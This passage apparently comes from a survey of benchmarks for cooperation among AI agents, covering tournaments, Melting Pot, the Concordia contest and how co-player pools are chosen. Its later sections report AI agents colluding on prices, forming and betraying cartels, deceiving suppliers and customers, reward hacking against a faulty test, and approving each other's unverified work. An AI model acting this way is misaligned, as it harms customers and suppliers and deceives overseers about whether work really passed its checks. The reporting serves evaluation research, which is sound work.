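Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models usually settled into cooperating with highly cooperative strategies and increasingly defected against hostile ones. They gained wins more slowly against adaptive strategies.

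A pool like this is varied, costs little to run, and lets everyone repeat tests against the same opponents. It can show whether a model retaliates, forgives or detects that a co-player never reacts, but not how the model will deal with other language models, which may bargain, misread the rules or behave differently when a prompt is reworded. An average over all 240 co-players also gives more weight to the types with the most variants, and a model's training data may include the published programs.

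The paper's numbers should be read with caution. It reports that, against opponents with a fixed strategy, the AI player cooperated in 81.4% of its moves and earned 4.25 points. At the stated payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can earn at most 3.37 points a round, so the two figures can't describe the same rounds on the same scale. The paper also contradicts itself about whether models adapt faster or slower than people when an opponent changes strategy. Only ten people took part.

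### Ten copies of one model

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests groups of ten copies of the same model. Each agent needs information that others hold, and it can request information, send it and submit finished tasks without penalty. Every agent has instructions to maximize the group's revenue. A simple script that always asks, shares and submits completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, groups of o3-mini 50%, and groups of o3, the more capable OpenAI model, only 17%.

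The group score alone doesn't show whether agents were unwilling to share or unable to do the work, so Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the script's output, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer, it reached only 15%. In its written reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to trade, and a small bonus for sharing nearly tripled its output.

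The cause is less clear for o3-mini. In ordinary runs, it sent 95 truthful replies for every 100 requests it received, yet it reached only 17% of the script's output when software made the requests. In every round, the software asks every agent that holds a missing piece. The model may have refused to share, as the researchers conclude, or it may have struggled to handle so many requests.

Testing copies of one model is a sensible way to predict how a company's own team of identical agents will work together, but it is less useful for predicting how mixed teams will. In a group of ten o3 agents, each one both withholds information and suffers from the others' withholding, so a score of 17% doesn't show how much damage a single o3 agent would do among nine Gemini agents.

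### Partners described as similar

A co-player's description can affect a model's choice even when there is no co-player to observe. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at 80% similarity and in none at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

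Cooperating with a similar partner can be a reasoned choice for a selfish player. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, mutual defection earns each player 1 point. Suppose a player believes that if it switches to cooperation, its partner will switch too with probability b and otherwise keep defecting. Switching then earns it an expected 2b points, which is more than 1 if b is above one half. This reasoning treats the player's own choice as evidence about its partner's choice. Many decision theorists reject that step, because the choice doesn't cause the partner to do anything.

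The models largely failed to account for where the similarity scores came from. In one test, five models were told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how a player will act. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B discounted such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores for five models and had them play one another. The average payoff was 1.02, close to the payoff for universal defection, when the scores came from answers to difficult exam questions, and 1.73 when they came from answers to moral questions. The players and the game were the same. Benchmark designers therefore have to report both who the co-players were and what the agents were told about them.

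This design isolates the effect of a model's belief about the pool, which ordinary matches can't do. It doesn't measure how a model responds to a partner's actual moves, because there is only one round.

### Differences that survive a change of pool

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides the best evidence for lasting differences between models. In the study, 25 models played 38 games against fixed strategies, copies of themselves and one another. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Four of Anthropic's larger models had rates within 2.5 percentage points of one another.

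These averages still depend on the pool, and the number of cooperation trials per model varies from 56 to 616, so the mix of opponents may vary too. First-round cooperation rates are more reliable because no model has seen its co-player move yet, so differences between models can't be reactions to the co-player's behavior. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99% to 100% of first rounds, and GPT-5 Nano in less than 3%.

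The games had a known last round, and Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in it. It therefore defected against every kind of opponent in the study, so changing the proportions of those opponents would not change its rate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, but that figure is an average over different opponents and could change with the pool.

Incompetent play also tends to lose points in most pools. In CoopEval, GPT-4o finished last or second to last in both the equal mix and the selected population, under every mechanism with figures for both. However, it ranked third of six when partners rotated and the partners' own records were visible. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o recognized the best move but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

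The evidence that a model's developer determines how cooperative it is looks weaker. Affonso calls the developer the best predictor of cooperation, and Zúñiga Bolívar's May study reaches a similar conclusion, but they disagree about which developer's models cooperate most. OpenAI's small models are the least cooperative in Affonso's data, but in the May study GPT-5.4 Mini had the most cooperative takeovers, reaching 70% with one prompt. The same model defected at every similarity level in the single-round test by Kundu and colleagues. These results are compatible, since a model can write good retaliating strategies for 1,000 rounds and still defect when there is only one. But they make it hard to call GPT-5.4 Mini cooperative or uncooperative without naming the test.

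*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared people with language models in a repeated dilemma played on a network. The models could reproduce the overall course of cooperation without fully matching how individual people responded to their neighbors. A change of neighbors could therefore affect people and models differently, even if their cooperation rates had been the same before.

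Findings about a particular model can also go out of date quickly. Affonso found that the cooperation rate of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Over a similar series, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. A company that tested GPT-4o Mini and then upgraded to GPT-5 Mini would have had an agent that defected nearly twice as often, even with the same co-players.

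## Testing agents with co-players they have not met

A developer who knows which co-players a benchmark uses can tune an agent to them, and the agent's score is then a poor guide to how it will do with others. The usual remedy is to test with held-out co-players, which neither the agent nor its developers have met. This catches failures that don't appear with familiar co-players, but the result still depends on which held-out co-players the designers chose.

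### Training on the pool

The computer-trained strategies in the Axelrod-Python library began as general designs, such as lookup tables and small neural networks, and learned by playing against the library's strategies. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, they took the top 11 places among 176 strategies in noise-free matches of 200 rounds.

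The winner, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, is a table with 64 entries. It picks each move by looking up the co-player's first two moves of the match and both players' two most recent moves. In a known pool, the opening moves may help it identify the co-player, since a program like Tester defects on its first move. If 5% of moves flip, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one of those two opening moves is wrong, and the strategy then uses the wrong part of its table for the rest of the match. A flipped recent move can also look like a deliberate test or a punishment. With 5% noise, the strategy drops out of the top 15.

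Glynatsi and colleagues ran the trained strategies under a wider range of conditions. The table shows how many of these strategies placed in each top 15. The counts are new and were made from the published rankings.

| Tournaments | Places in the top 15 |
|---|---|
| Fixed length, no noise | 10 |
| Up to 10% noise | 7 |
| Up to a 10% chance of ending after each round | 5 |
| Both | 1 |

The last row is the least certain because it comes from only 117 tournaments. In the earlier version by Glynatsi and Knight, where both probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1, the trained strategies took no top-15 places outside the standard tournaments.

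The one trained strategy in the last row, Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05, is also the only strategy in all four top 15s. It was trained with 5% noise, while Evolved FSM 16, which has the same design, was trained without noise. In the 2017 tournaments, the noise-trained version scored only 0.033 points a round less than the other when there was no noise, and 0.140 more when 5% of moves were flipped.

All these tournaments drew their opponents from the library that had supplied the training pool, so they show how the strategies perform under changed conditions, not against new opponents. The tournament that added Axelrod's 63 original entries is better evidence on new opponents, and the top two trained strategies kept their places in it. Training against a large pool does seem to help against new opponents. Glynatsi and colleagues find that earlier tournament winners, which faced far fewer opponents,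 no longer rank near the top in large pools, and suspect that this is because those opponents varied too little.

### The Melting Pot protocol

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark that tests agents with co-players they did not meet in training. The agents learn by trial and error in small video-game worlds, where each agent sees only its own surroundings. Developers may train their agents in each game for as long as they like, but never with the background population, the bots that join the game for the test. Each test scenario combines a game with a background population. The first version had 21 games and about 85 scenarios.

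Leibo and colleagues use self-driving cars to explain the design. A manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and they have to drive well in both cases. Melting Pot therefore varies how many of the players are focal agents, the ones under test, rather than bots. Focal agents are the majority in "resident" scenarios and the minority in "visitor" scenarios. In "universalization" scenarios, copies of a single policy control every player, which tests what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

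The main score is the average return of the m focal players:

$$\bar R_{focal} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Here R_i is the total reward that player i collects in a game, averaged over random draws of focal and background players. The bots' rewards don't count toward it, though Leibo and colleagues suggest tracking them separately.

The same three tests can be applied to the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose four players each play a ten-round match against each of the others, and every background player always defects. The focal players then average these points per match:

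| Focal strategy | All four are copies | Three focal, one background | One focal, three background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 23 | 9 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Testing agents only with copies of themselves doesn't distinguish Tit for Tat from an unconditional cooperator. Testing with a lone visitor does, but it ranks Always defect first.

### When training for the group backfires

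Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, each in a selfish and a prosocial version. Each selfish agent maximized its own reward, while the prosocial agents shared their rewards and so maximized the group's average.

In Stag Hunt, two players do best if they both hunt stag, but a player who hunts stag alone gets little, and hunting hare is safe. For two of the algorithms, prosocial agents scored about as well as selfish ones when they played with their training partners. In the test scenarios, the prosocial agents' scores fell closer to those of a player that moves at random. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, because everyone they met in training did so, and so defectors could exploit them. The same thing happened in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

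Clean Up gave the opposite result. Players earn rewards by harvesting in an orchard, which stops producing if the nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river helps everyone but takes time away from harvesting. Only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play.

Prosocial agents did worse over the whole benchmark, partly because they were exploited. Another reason is that when agents share rewards, each has trouble telling whether its own actions helped, and some learn to do nothing while others earn. The experiment shows that agents can look equally good among familiar partners and very different among strangers. The better training goal depends on the game, so the experiment doesn't show that training for the group is a mistake.

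Melting Pot also draws each focal player independently from the trained group, so agents can't count on a fixed division of labor. In one game about chemical reactions, agents trained with an algorithm called OPRE did well together and in the other scenarios, but poorly when copies of one agent filled every place. Some of them had evidently learned specialized roles. Specialization is a serious weakness in cars from one manufacturer, which may meet in any combination. It matters less for a team that will always work together, which makes this feature of the protocol easier to dispute.

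### What the Melting Pot numbers mean

Melting Pot's published scores depend on the agents under test as well as on the bots. In each scenario, the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1, so adding a stronger agent lowers the scores of the others. A later contest instead used a fixed range set by baseline agents, where a score above 1 means an agent beat the best baseline and a score below 0 means it did worse than the worst (*Beyond the high score*, 2025).

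Leibo and colleagues also trained "exploiters", which learn directly on a single test scenario. In Capture the Flag, the ordinary agents scored far below the exploiters, and this gap gives a rough idea of how much an agent can gain from practicing with the test's co-players. But an exploiter's score isn't always an upper limit. In Clean Up, a game that requires cooperation, the exploiters failed because each one maximized only its own reward.

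A paper can also use Melting Pot's games without its held-out test scenarios. *CoDreamer* (2024), which studies agents that communicate, trains and evaluates them only in the original games and replaces individual rewards with the group's total. The paper is open about both choices, and they suit its purpose, but its results can't show how the agents would treat strangers or partners with different interests.

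### The Concordia contest

Smith and colleagues applied the design to language-model agents in a 2024 contest. The agents write their intended actions in a simulated world, and a game master decides what happens. In the five settings, merchants haggle over fruit, friends choose a pub, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and the cast of a reality show plays games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

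Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Contestants wrote only the code around it, which could manage its memory, do calculations and choose its prompts. Using a single model kept richer teams from winning with a better one, but it limits what the scores can show about other models. Smith and colleagues report that the model sometimes failed to produce meaningful output.

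In the final test, 25 teams' agents faced 14 held-out scenarios. The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score in each scenario) to 1 (the highest). Results varied widely, and in one scenario the average approached 0.9. Only five agents did significantly better than the organizers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". A scenario that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behavior typically lowered an agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

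Several contestants reported that their agents scored much higher during development than in the final test. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the development scenarios, adapting to details that didn't carry over. That is plausible, but there are at least two other possible reasons.

One explanation is luck. Contestants could submit a new version every day for two months and see its score, and they made 878 submissions in total. If a team submits 30 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be too high by about two standard deviations of the random error. The final test may also have been harder, because it included some uncooperative co-players. Running the final agents again on the development scenarios would remove the effect of luck. Running them on new scenarios with only cooperative co-players would help separate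 the other two explanations.

Smith and colleagues deliberately made most of the background agents cooperation-oriented and told contestants so. The scenarios were meant to reward agents that found opportunities for mutual gain. But if cooperating nearly always benefits an agent, a test can't distinguish an agent that recognizes a trustworthy partner from one that trusts everybody. The final test included uncooperative co-players to check for this, but they count for much less in the overall average.

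This also affects how to read the score. The protocol defines it as the share of agents in a scenario that play cooperatively, but according to the paper's appendix, the contest's scores are based on each agent's own returns. The two measures should roughly agree when agents earn more by cooperating skillfully. They can differ when the co-players are hostile, because an agent may then earn the most by refusing to cooperate.

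### Coordinating with strangers

Two related lines of research study agents that meet for the first time in games where all players want the same outcome. One is zero-shot coordination, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, and in which developers train agents separately and then have them play together without practicing together first.

A game with ten levers shows the difficulty. Two players each pull a lever and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent that trains with copies of itself will settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point every time. An agent trained separately will probably settle on a different one. If each of the nine is equally likely, the two agents match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would earn 0.9 points every time if both chose the tenth lever, the only one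 that stands out.

Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, which relabels equivalent options at random during training so that an agent can't rely on an arbitrary convention. Researchers commonly test such methods by pairing agents from separate training runs of the same method. This test suits a company that wants its own agents to work together without practice. In an open market, an agent will also meet partners from developers that use other methods, and it may not cooperate well with them even if it passes this test.

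Peter Stone and colleagues proposed ad hoc teamwork as a research problem in 2010, dropping the assumption that all teammates trained in the same way. To compare two agents, they draw a task and a team at random, remove one member, and try each agent in the empty place. The better agent is the one whose teams have higher total scores. The sets of tasks and teammates are explicit inputs, so the comparison is always relative to a stated pool.

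Neither approach covers everything a cooperation benchmark needs. A stranger has no reason to mislead its partner in the lever game, but may gain by doing so in the Prisoner's Dilemma. There, an agent has to find out both what its co-player will do and what its goal is.

### Generating diverse partners

Writing hundreds of co-players by hand is slow, so researchers often train them instead. Leibo and colleagues describe the behavior they want and reward a bot for producing it. For more complex behavior, they train several simple skills and connect them with a short program. One of their Clean Up bots, for example, cleans the river only if other players are cleaning. They watch each candidate in 10 to 30 games and reject those that don't behave as intended. Such a pool can only be as varied as the behaviors its designers think of.

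Other methods generate more of the variety automatically. In Fictitious Co-Play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, developers train partners from different random starting points and keep copies from several stages of training, so the pool includes both weak and skilled partners. But separate training runs can still produce very similar behavior. Rujikorn Charakorn and colleagues (2023) address this by training partners that do well with copies of themselves but badly with one another.

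This makes the partners different, but possibly in an unhelpful way. A partner can meet the goal by learning to recognize outsiders and then sabotaging the game when it plays with them, much as Southampton's helpers did in the 2004 tournament. A pool of such partners would be diverse by this measure but useless as a test of cooperation, because nothing the tested agent did would help.

*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) also tries to improve how an agent responds to varied partners. It trains agents in six Melting Pot games, including Stag Hunt, Clean Up and the Prisoner's Dilemma. If developers train agents on such games and generate partners with the same methods as a test's designers, the co-players in the test may resemble the agents' training partners.

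### A held-out pool is still a pool

Keeping the co-players secret prevents developers from tuning an agent to them, but the score is still a weighted sum over particular opponents.

The Concordia contest shows how much this can matter. After the held-out test, Smith and colleagues had the top five agents and the baseline play one another. The table shows each agent's place in the two rounds.

| Agent | Held-out scenarios (26 agents) | Final cross-play (6 agents) |
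|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1st | 6th |
| Fluffyagent | 2nd | 2nd |
| SSCT super agent | 3rd | 4th |
| Taehun cgcal | 4th | 1st |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5th | 3rd |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16th | 5th |

The agent that did best with the unfamiliar co-players provided by the designers did worst with the other finalists, finishing behind even the baseline. The rank correlation between the two rounds is −0.14, so the first-round ranking did not help predict the second. Smith and colleagues also ranked the finalists by three voting rules, which gave the same top three as the Elo ratings.

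Some of the reshuffling may be luck. The top five were so close in the held-out round that their Elo ratings implied only a 54% chance of the first-placed agent beating the fifth. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the leader's fall below the baseline, because the same ratings implied a 65% chance of the leader beating the baseline. Smith and colleagues don't establish why it fell. If the contest had stopped after the held-out round, a different agent would have won.

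### How diverse is the pool?

The number of co-players is a poor measure of diversity, because many of them may behave alike. Ecologists have a similar problem when they compare habitats, and one of their measures carries over. After grouping co-players that behave alike into types, let p_k be the total weight of type k. The effective number of types is

$$N_{eff} = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

Suppose a pool has ten equally weighted programs, with eight close variants of Tit for Tat, one Always defect and one Random. Its effective number is 1/(0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5. A pool with the same three types in equal numbers has an effective number of 3, even if it contains only three programs.

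This measure requires a decision about which co-players count as alike, and it can also be high when the variety in a pool doesn't test anything. A pool split evenly between Always cooperate and Always defect has an effective number of 2, but the best reply to both is to defect in every round, so an agent can earn the maximum score without telling them apart. If Tit for Tat replaces Always cooperate, the effective number is still 2, but the best reply now depends on the opponent, because defecting against Tit for Tat before the last round loses more points than it gains.

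To test whether agents adapt, then, designers need co-players that require different responses, not just ones that behave differently. Arrasy Rahman and colleagues call this best-response diversity and use it to generate training partners for ad hoc teamwork. But a pool can require many different responses and still leave out the co-players an agent will meet.

Diversity also affects how to divide co-players between training and testing. Suppose a designer writes 20 variants of a conditional cooperator, publishes 15 and holds out five. An agent trained on the 15 has, in effect, already met the other five. Holding out a whole type, such as every co-player that opens by defecting, is a harder test and more like meeting something new. Comparing an agent's scores on held-out variants and held-out types would show how much of its success depends on familiar types.

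### How a test ages

A held-out pool loses its value once developers can train on it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the benchmark to more than 50 games and more than 250 test scenarios. Its training rule is "anything goes" as long as researchers don't train on the test set. Anyone who downloads the benchmark gets the test bots, so the rule depends on trust.

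Trust works less well with language models, because a developer can break the rule by accident. Smith and colleagues published the code for Concordia's scenarios so that others could repeat the contest. That code, along with discussions of which tactics worked, may since have entered the internet text used to train language models. Contestants who build agents on a model trained on that text could try to follow every rule and still test their agents with co-players that appeared in the model's training data.

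A pool can also go out of date without leaking. Most of the trained strategies in the Axelrod library learned from a version that didn't yet include DBS, which later beat them in noisy tournaments. The researchers who trained them note that the top places sometimes change as the library grows, and that the strategies are not retrained automatically. Bots from 2021 may likewise be poor stand-ins for the agents people use now.

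Leibo and colleagues expected to turn improved agents into new background bots, so that the test would get harder as agents got better. But scores from the new pool aren't comparable with scores from the old one. If an agent scores 0.6 one year and its successor scores 0.5 the next, the successor may be worse or the new bots may be tougher. Running the old agent on the new pool would settle which, but this requires a working copy of the old agent.

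Designers could instead keep the test pool private permanently. This prevents developers from training agents against it, but outsiders can't check whether the choice of co-players favored one agent, as the inclusion of Graaskamp and Downing favored Tit for Tat. As a compromise, designers could describe the types of co-player at the start, keep the programs private while the test is in use, and release them when a new pool replaces them.

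Open tournaments solve part of the problem because the entrants supply unfamiliar co-players each time. For this reason, Leibo and colleagues count Axelrod's contests as an early test of generalization. But the organizers have little control over the pool, and the entrants may know one another. The Concordia contest disqualified multiple entries from one participant and entries that overlapped heavily, a rule that would have excluded Southampton's 60 programs.

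## When cooperation is not responsible behaviour

The scores described so far count only the players' moves and payoffs, but many real dealings also affect other people. When two shops both keep their prices high, they are cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and their customers pay more. A benchmark that reported only the shops' cooperation rate and profits would give them very high scores.

### Two sellers and their customers

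Suppose two sellers buy water for $1.00 a bottle and each charges either $2.50 or $2.00. Every day, 100 customers buy one bottle each from the cheaper seller, or split evenly between the two if the prices are the same. A bottle is worth $3.00 to each customer, so a customer gains $0.50 by buying at $2.50 and $1.00 by buying at $2.00.

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Customers' gain |
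|---|---|---|---|
| Both $2.50 | $75 | $75 | $50 |
| First $2.00, second $2.50 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Both $2.00 | $50 | $50 | $100 |

These profits form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging $2.50 counts as cooperating. Two sellers that always charge $2.50 have a cooperation rate of 100% and the highest possible joint profit, $150 a day. That is $50 more than they earn when both charge $2.00, and customers pay the extra $50. If either seller defects, every customer gets the low price.

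In this example, everyone buys a bottle at either price. When higher prices drive some customers away, the customers lose more than the sellers gain. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a market of this kind with four sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. If seller i charges p_i, its sales are

$$q_i = \frac{e^{4(2-p_i)}}{1+\sum_j e^{4(2-p_j)}}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. In this standard model of demand, the customers' benefit is

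$$\tfrac14 \ln\Big(1+\sum_j e^{4(2-p_j)}\Big)$$

The table gives new calculations from these two formulas.

| Prices | Joint profit of the four sellers | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All charge 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| One charges 1.50, the others 2.05 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| All charge 2.05 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| All charge 2.70 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

At the competitive price of 1.33, no seller can gain by changing only its own price. A single owner of all four firms would charge the monopoly price of 2.05. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises the sellers' joint profit by a little under 0.5 and costs the customers 0.66.

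The last row shows why profit is an unreliable sign of collusion. Sellers that charge far more than the monopoly price lose so many sales that their profit falls to the competitive level. Their profit makes them seem to be competing, but their customers have lost about 95% of the benefit.

### Pricing agents that never communicate

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. After each period, each agent received both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for the next period. The agents couldn't communicate, and they weren't given the demand formula or told that the competitor was a computer. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

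The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was the main goal, while the other pointed out that a firm usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, and with the first, the firms' joint profit came close to what a monopolist would earn. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that their findings also hold with GPT-5.2, with noise, and with different pricing agents in the same market.

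On average, the agents responded to price rises by raising their own prices, and to price cuts with cuts that faded over several periods. This resembles the mixture of retaliation and forgiveness that Axelrod praised in Tit for Tat. In a market, such behaviour can keep prices high without any agreement.

Lee's experiment tested four inexpensive models in the four-seller market, in 11 combinations with 20 runs of 200 periods each. The collusion index is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. Markets with four copies of one model reached 79% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 24% for DeepSeek Flash and about zero for GPT-5 nano. The GPT sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, so their index of about zero does not mean that they competed or that customers got low prices.

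Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Gemini also earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in mixed markets, because its rivals priced a few cents below it. A regulator looking for the most profitable seller would therefore miss the one that had pushed prices up.

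### Cartels in a vending-machine test

Other tests let agents talk. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. An arena version puts several models' machines at the same location and lets the models email one another.

In a July 2026 arena game, three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle to resell. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. In Prisoner's Dilemma terms, Sol defected, and its customers paid a cent less per bottle than the agreed minimum. But Sol had also proposed a cartel and deceived its members, which is hardly responsible, so neither a high nor a low cooperation rate would describe its conduct well.

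Rates of collusion have varied widely between models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. In the newest arena results, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games.

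This looks like a real improvement, but the opponents had also changed. Opus 5.5 played four arena games against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, neither of which colluded. Its repeated refusals suggest that a lack of willing partners wasn't the only reason it didn't collude, but they don't show how it would respond to more persistent partners.

All three newer models also deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced amounts. It also refused refunds to customers. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four games, kept goods it had not paid for. A score based on the bank balance rewards all of this, and all three models would have passed a test that checked only for cartels.

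### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents can also cooperate against the interests of the person who assigned the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Reward hacking here means cheating to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and asked agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

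When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions and see whether the automated check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents seem to have treated the "accepted" label partly as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents could also learn from the cheat how to pass the test, so rejecting it wasn't enough to prevent copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated.

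Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the record experiments, because Vaid placed only the first cheater in each network, and agents with cheating neighbors may have differed in other ways. When planted honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings.

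The evidence on whether the habit lasts is mixed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. In the networks, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Agents that rarely cheat in solo tests can therefore still cheat often in a team. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one of them will. If an automated check then accepts the cheat and the other agents can see it, most of them are likely to cheat too. In the real teams, the cheating rate was already 33% in the first round. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions that said the check would accept code that passed the visible tests.

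These effects may be larger or smaller in other work. Most agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat under any condition, so cheating doesn't always spread.

An agent's past partners can affect its behaviour even after they are gone. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had learned to approve each other's unverified work. After a new agent replaced one member of a pair, the remaining agent kept approving unverified work even without a reward for doing so. The new agent did this only if the reward was still in place, in which case collusion formed again. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion every time. A test that starts every agent with an empty memory would miss this behaviour.

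### Measures that count other players

For Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues also propose two measures of how the tested agents affect the background population. The first is the background players' average return. The second is how equally they share it. For m background players, with r_i as player i's return and any negative return counted as zero,

$$Q = 1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |r_i-r_j|}{2m\sum_i r_i}$$

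Q is 1 when every background player earns the same. If three players earn 30, 0 and 0, it is 1/3. (Leibo and colleagues write that Q is 0 when only one player earns anything, but the formula gives 1/m for m background players.) Q counts losses as zeros, so it is the same whether a player loses 1 point or 100.

Leibo and colleagues calculated both measures for scenarios in which the tested agents didn't outnumber the background players. On average, background players earned more alongside prosocial agents, which had trained to maximize the group's reward, than alongside selfish ones. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned to do their part. Equality usually didn't fall. In Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, prosocial agents greatly increased the background players' returns but made those returns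 slightly less equal. This was probably because not every background player could find a cooperator to pair with or exploit.

The prosocial agents scored lower themselves, so which kind of agent is better depends on whose returns count. But a high background return isn't always a sign of good conduct. In the ten-round matches at the start, a constant defector scored 50 points against Always cooperate and 14 against Tit for Tat.

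These measures also wouldn't have protected the water sellers' customers. If one seller is the tested agent and the other belongs to the background population, a move from low to high prices raises the background seller's profit from $50 to $75, which counts as a benefit. The customers aren't players, so they have no return to include in the average. To include them, a designer has to make them players or calculate their loss separately, as in the two tables of sellers.

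### Testing one agent at a time

Some agents behave responsibly whatever the agents around them do, and developers can test the disposition of those agents alone. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule when it worked alone, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Lee likewise concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model, although the evidence comes from markets, not from solo tests.

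It is difficult to know beforehand which agents are like this. When the record contained no accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 17%. With one accepted cheat in the record, the rates were 86% and 58%. A developer who chose GPT-4.1 for its lower rate in the first test would have chosen the model that cheated more in the second.

A test can still use one live agent at a time if it recreates what that agent would see from the group. Many of Vaid's experiments did this by planting the teammates' record. Even the sentence about acceptance affected agents working alone, and 30 of 68 cheated after reading it. Such tests are much cheaper than running a large team, and they work well when the designer knows what messages and records the agent will see. But they can't show how often cheating will start or how far it will spread.

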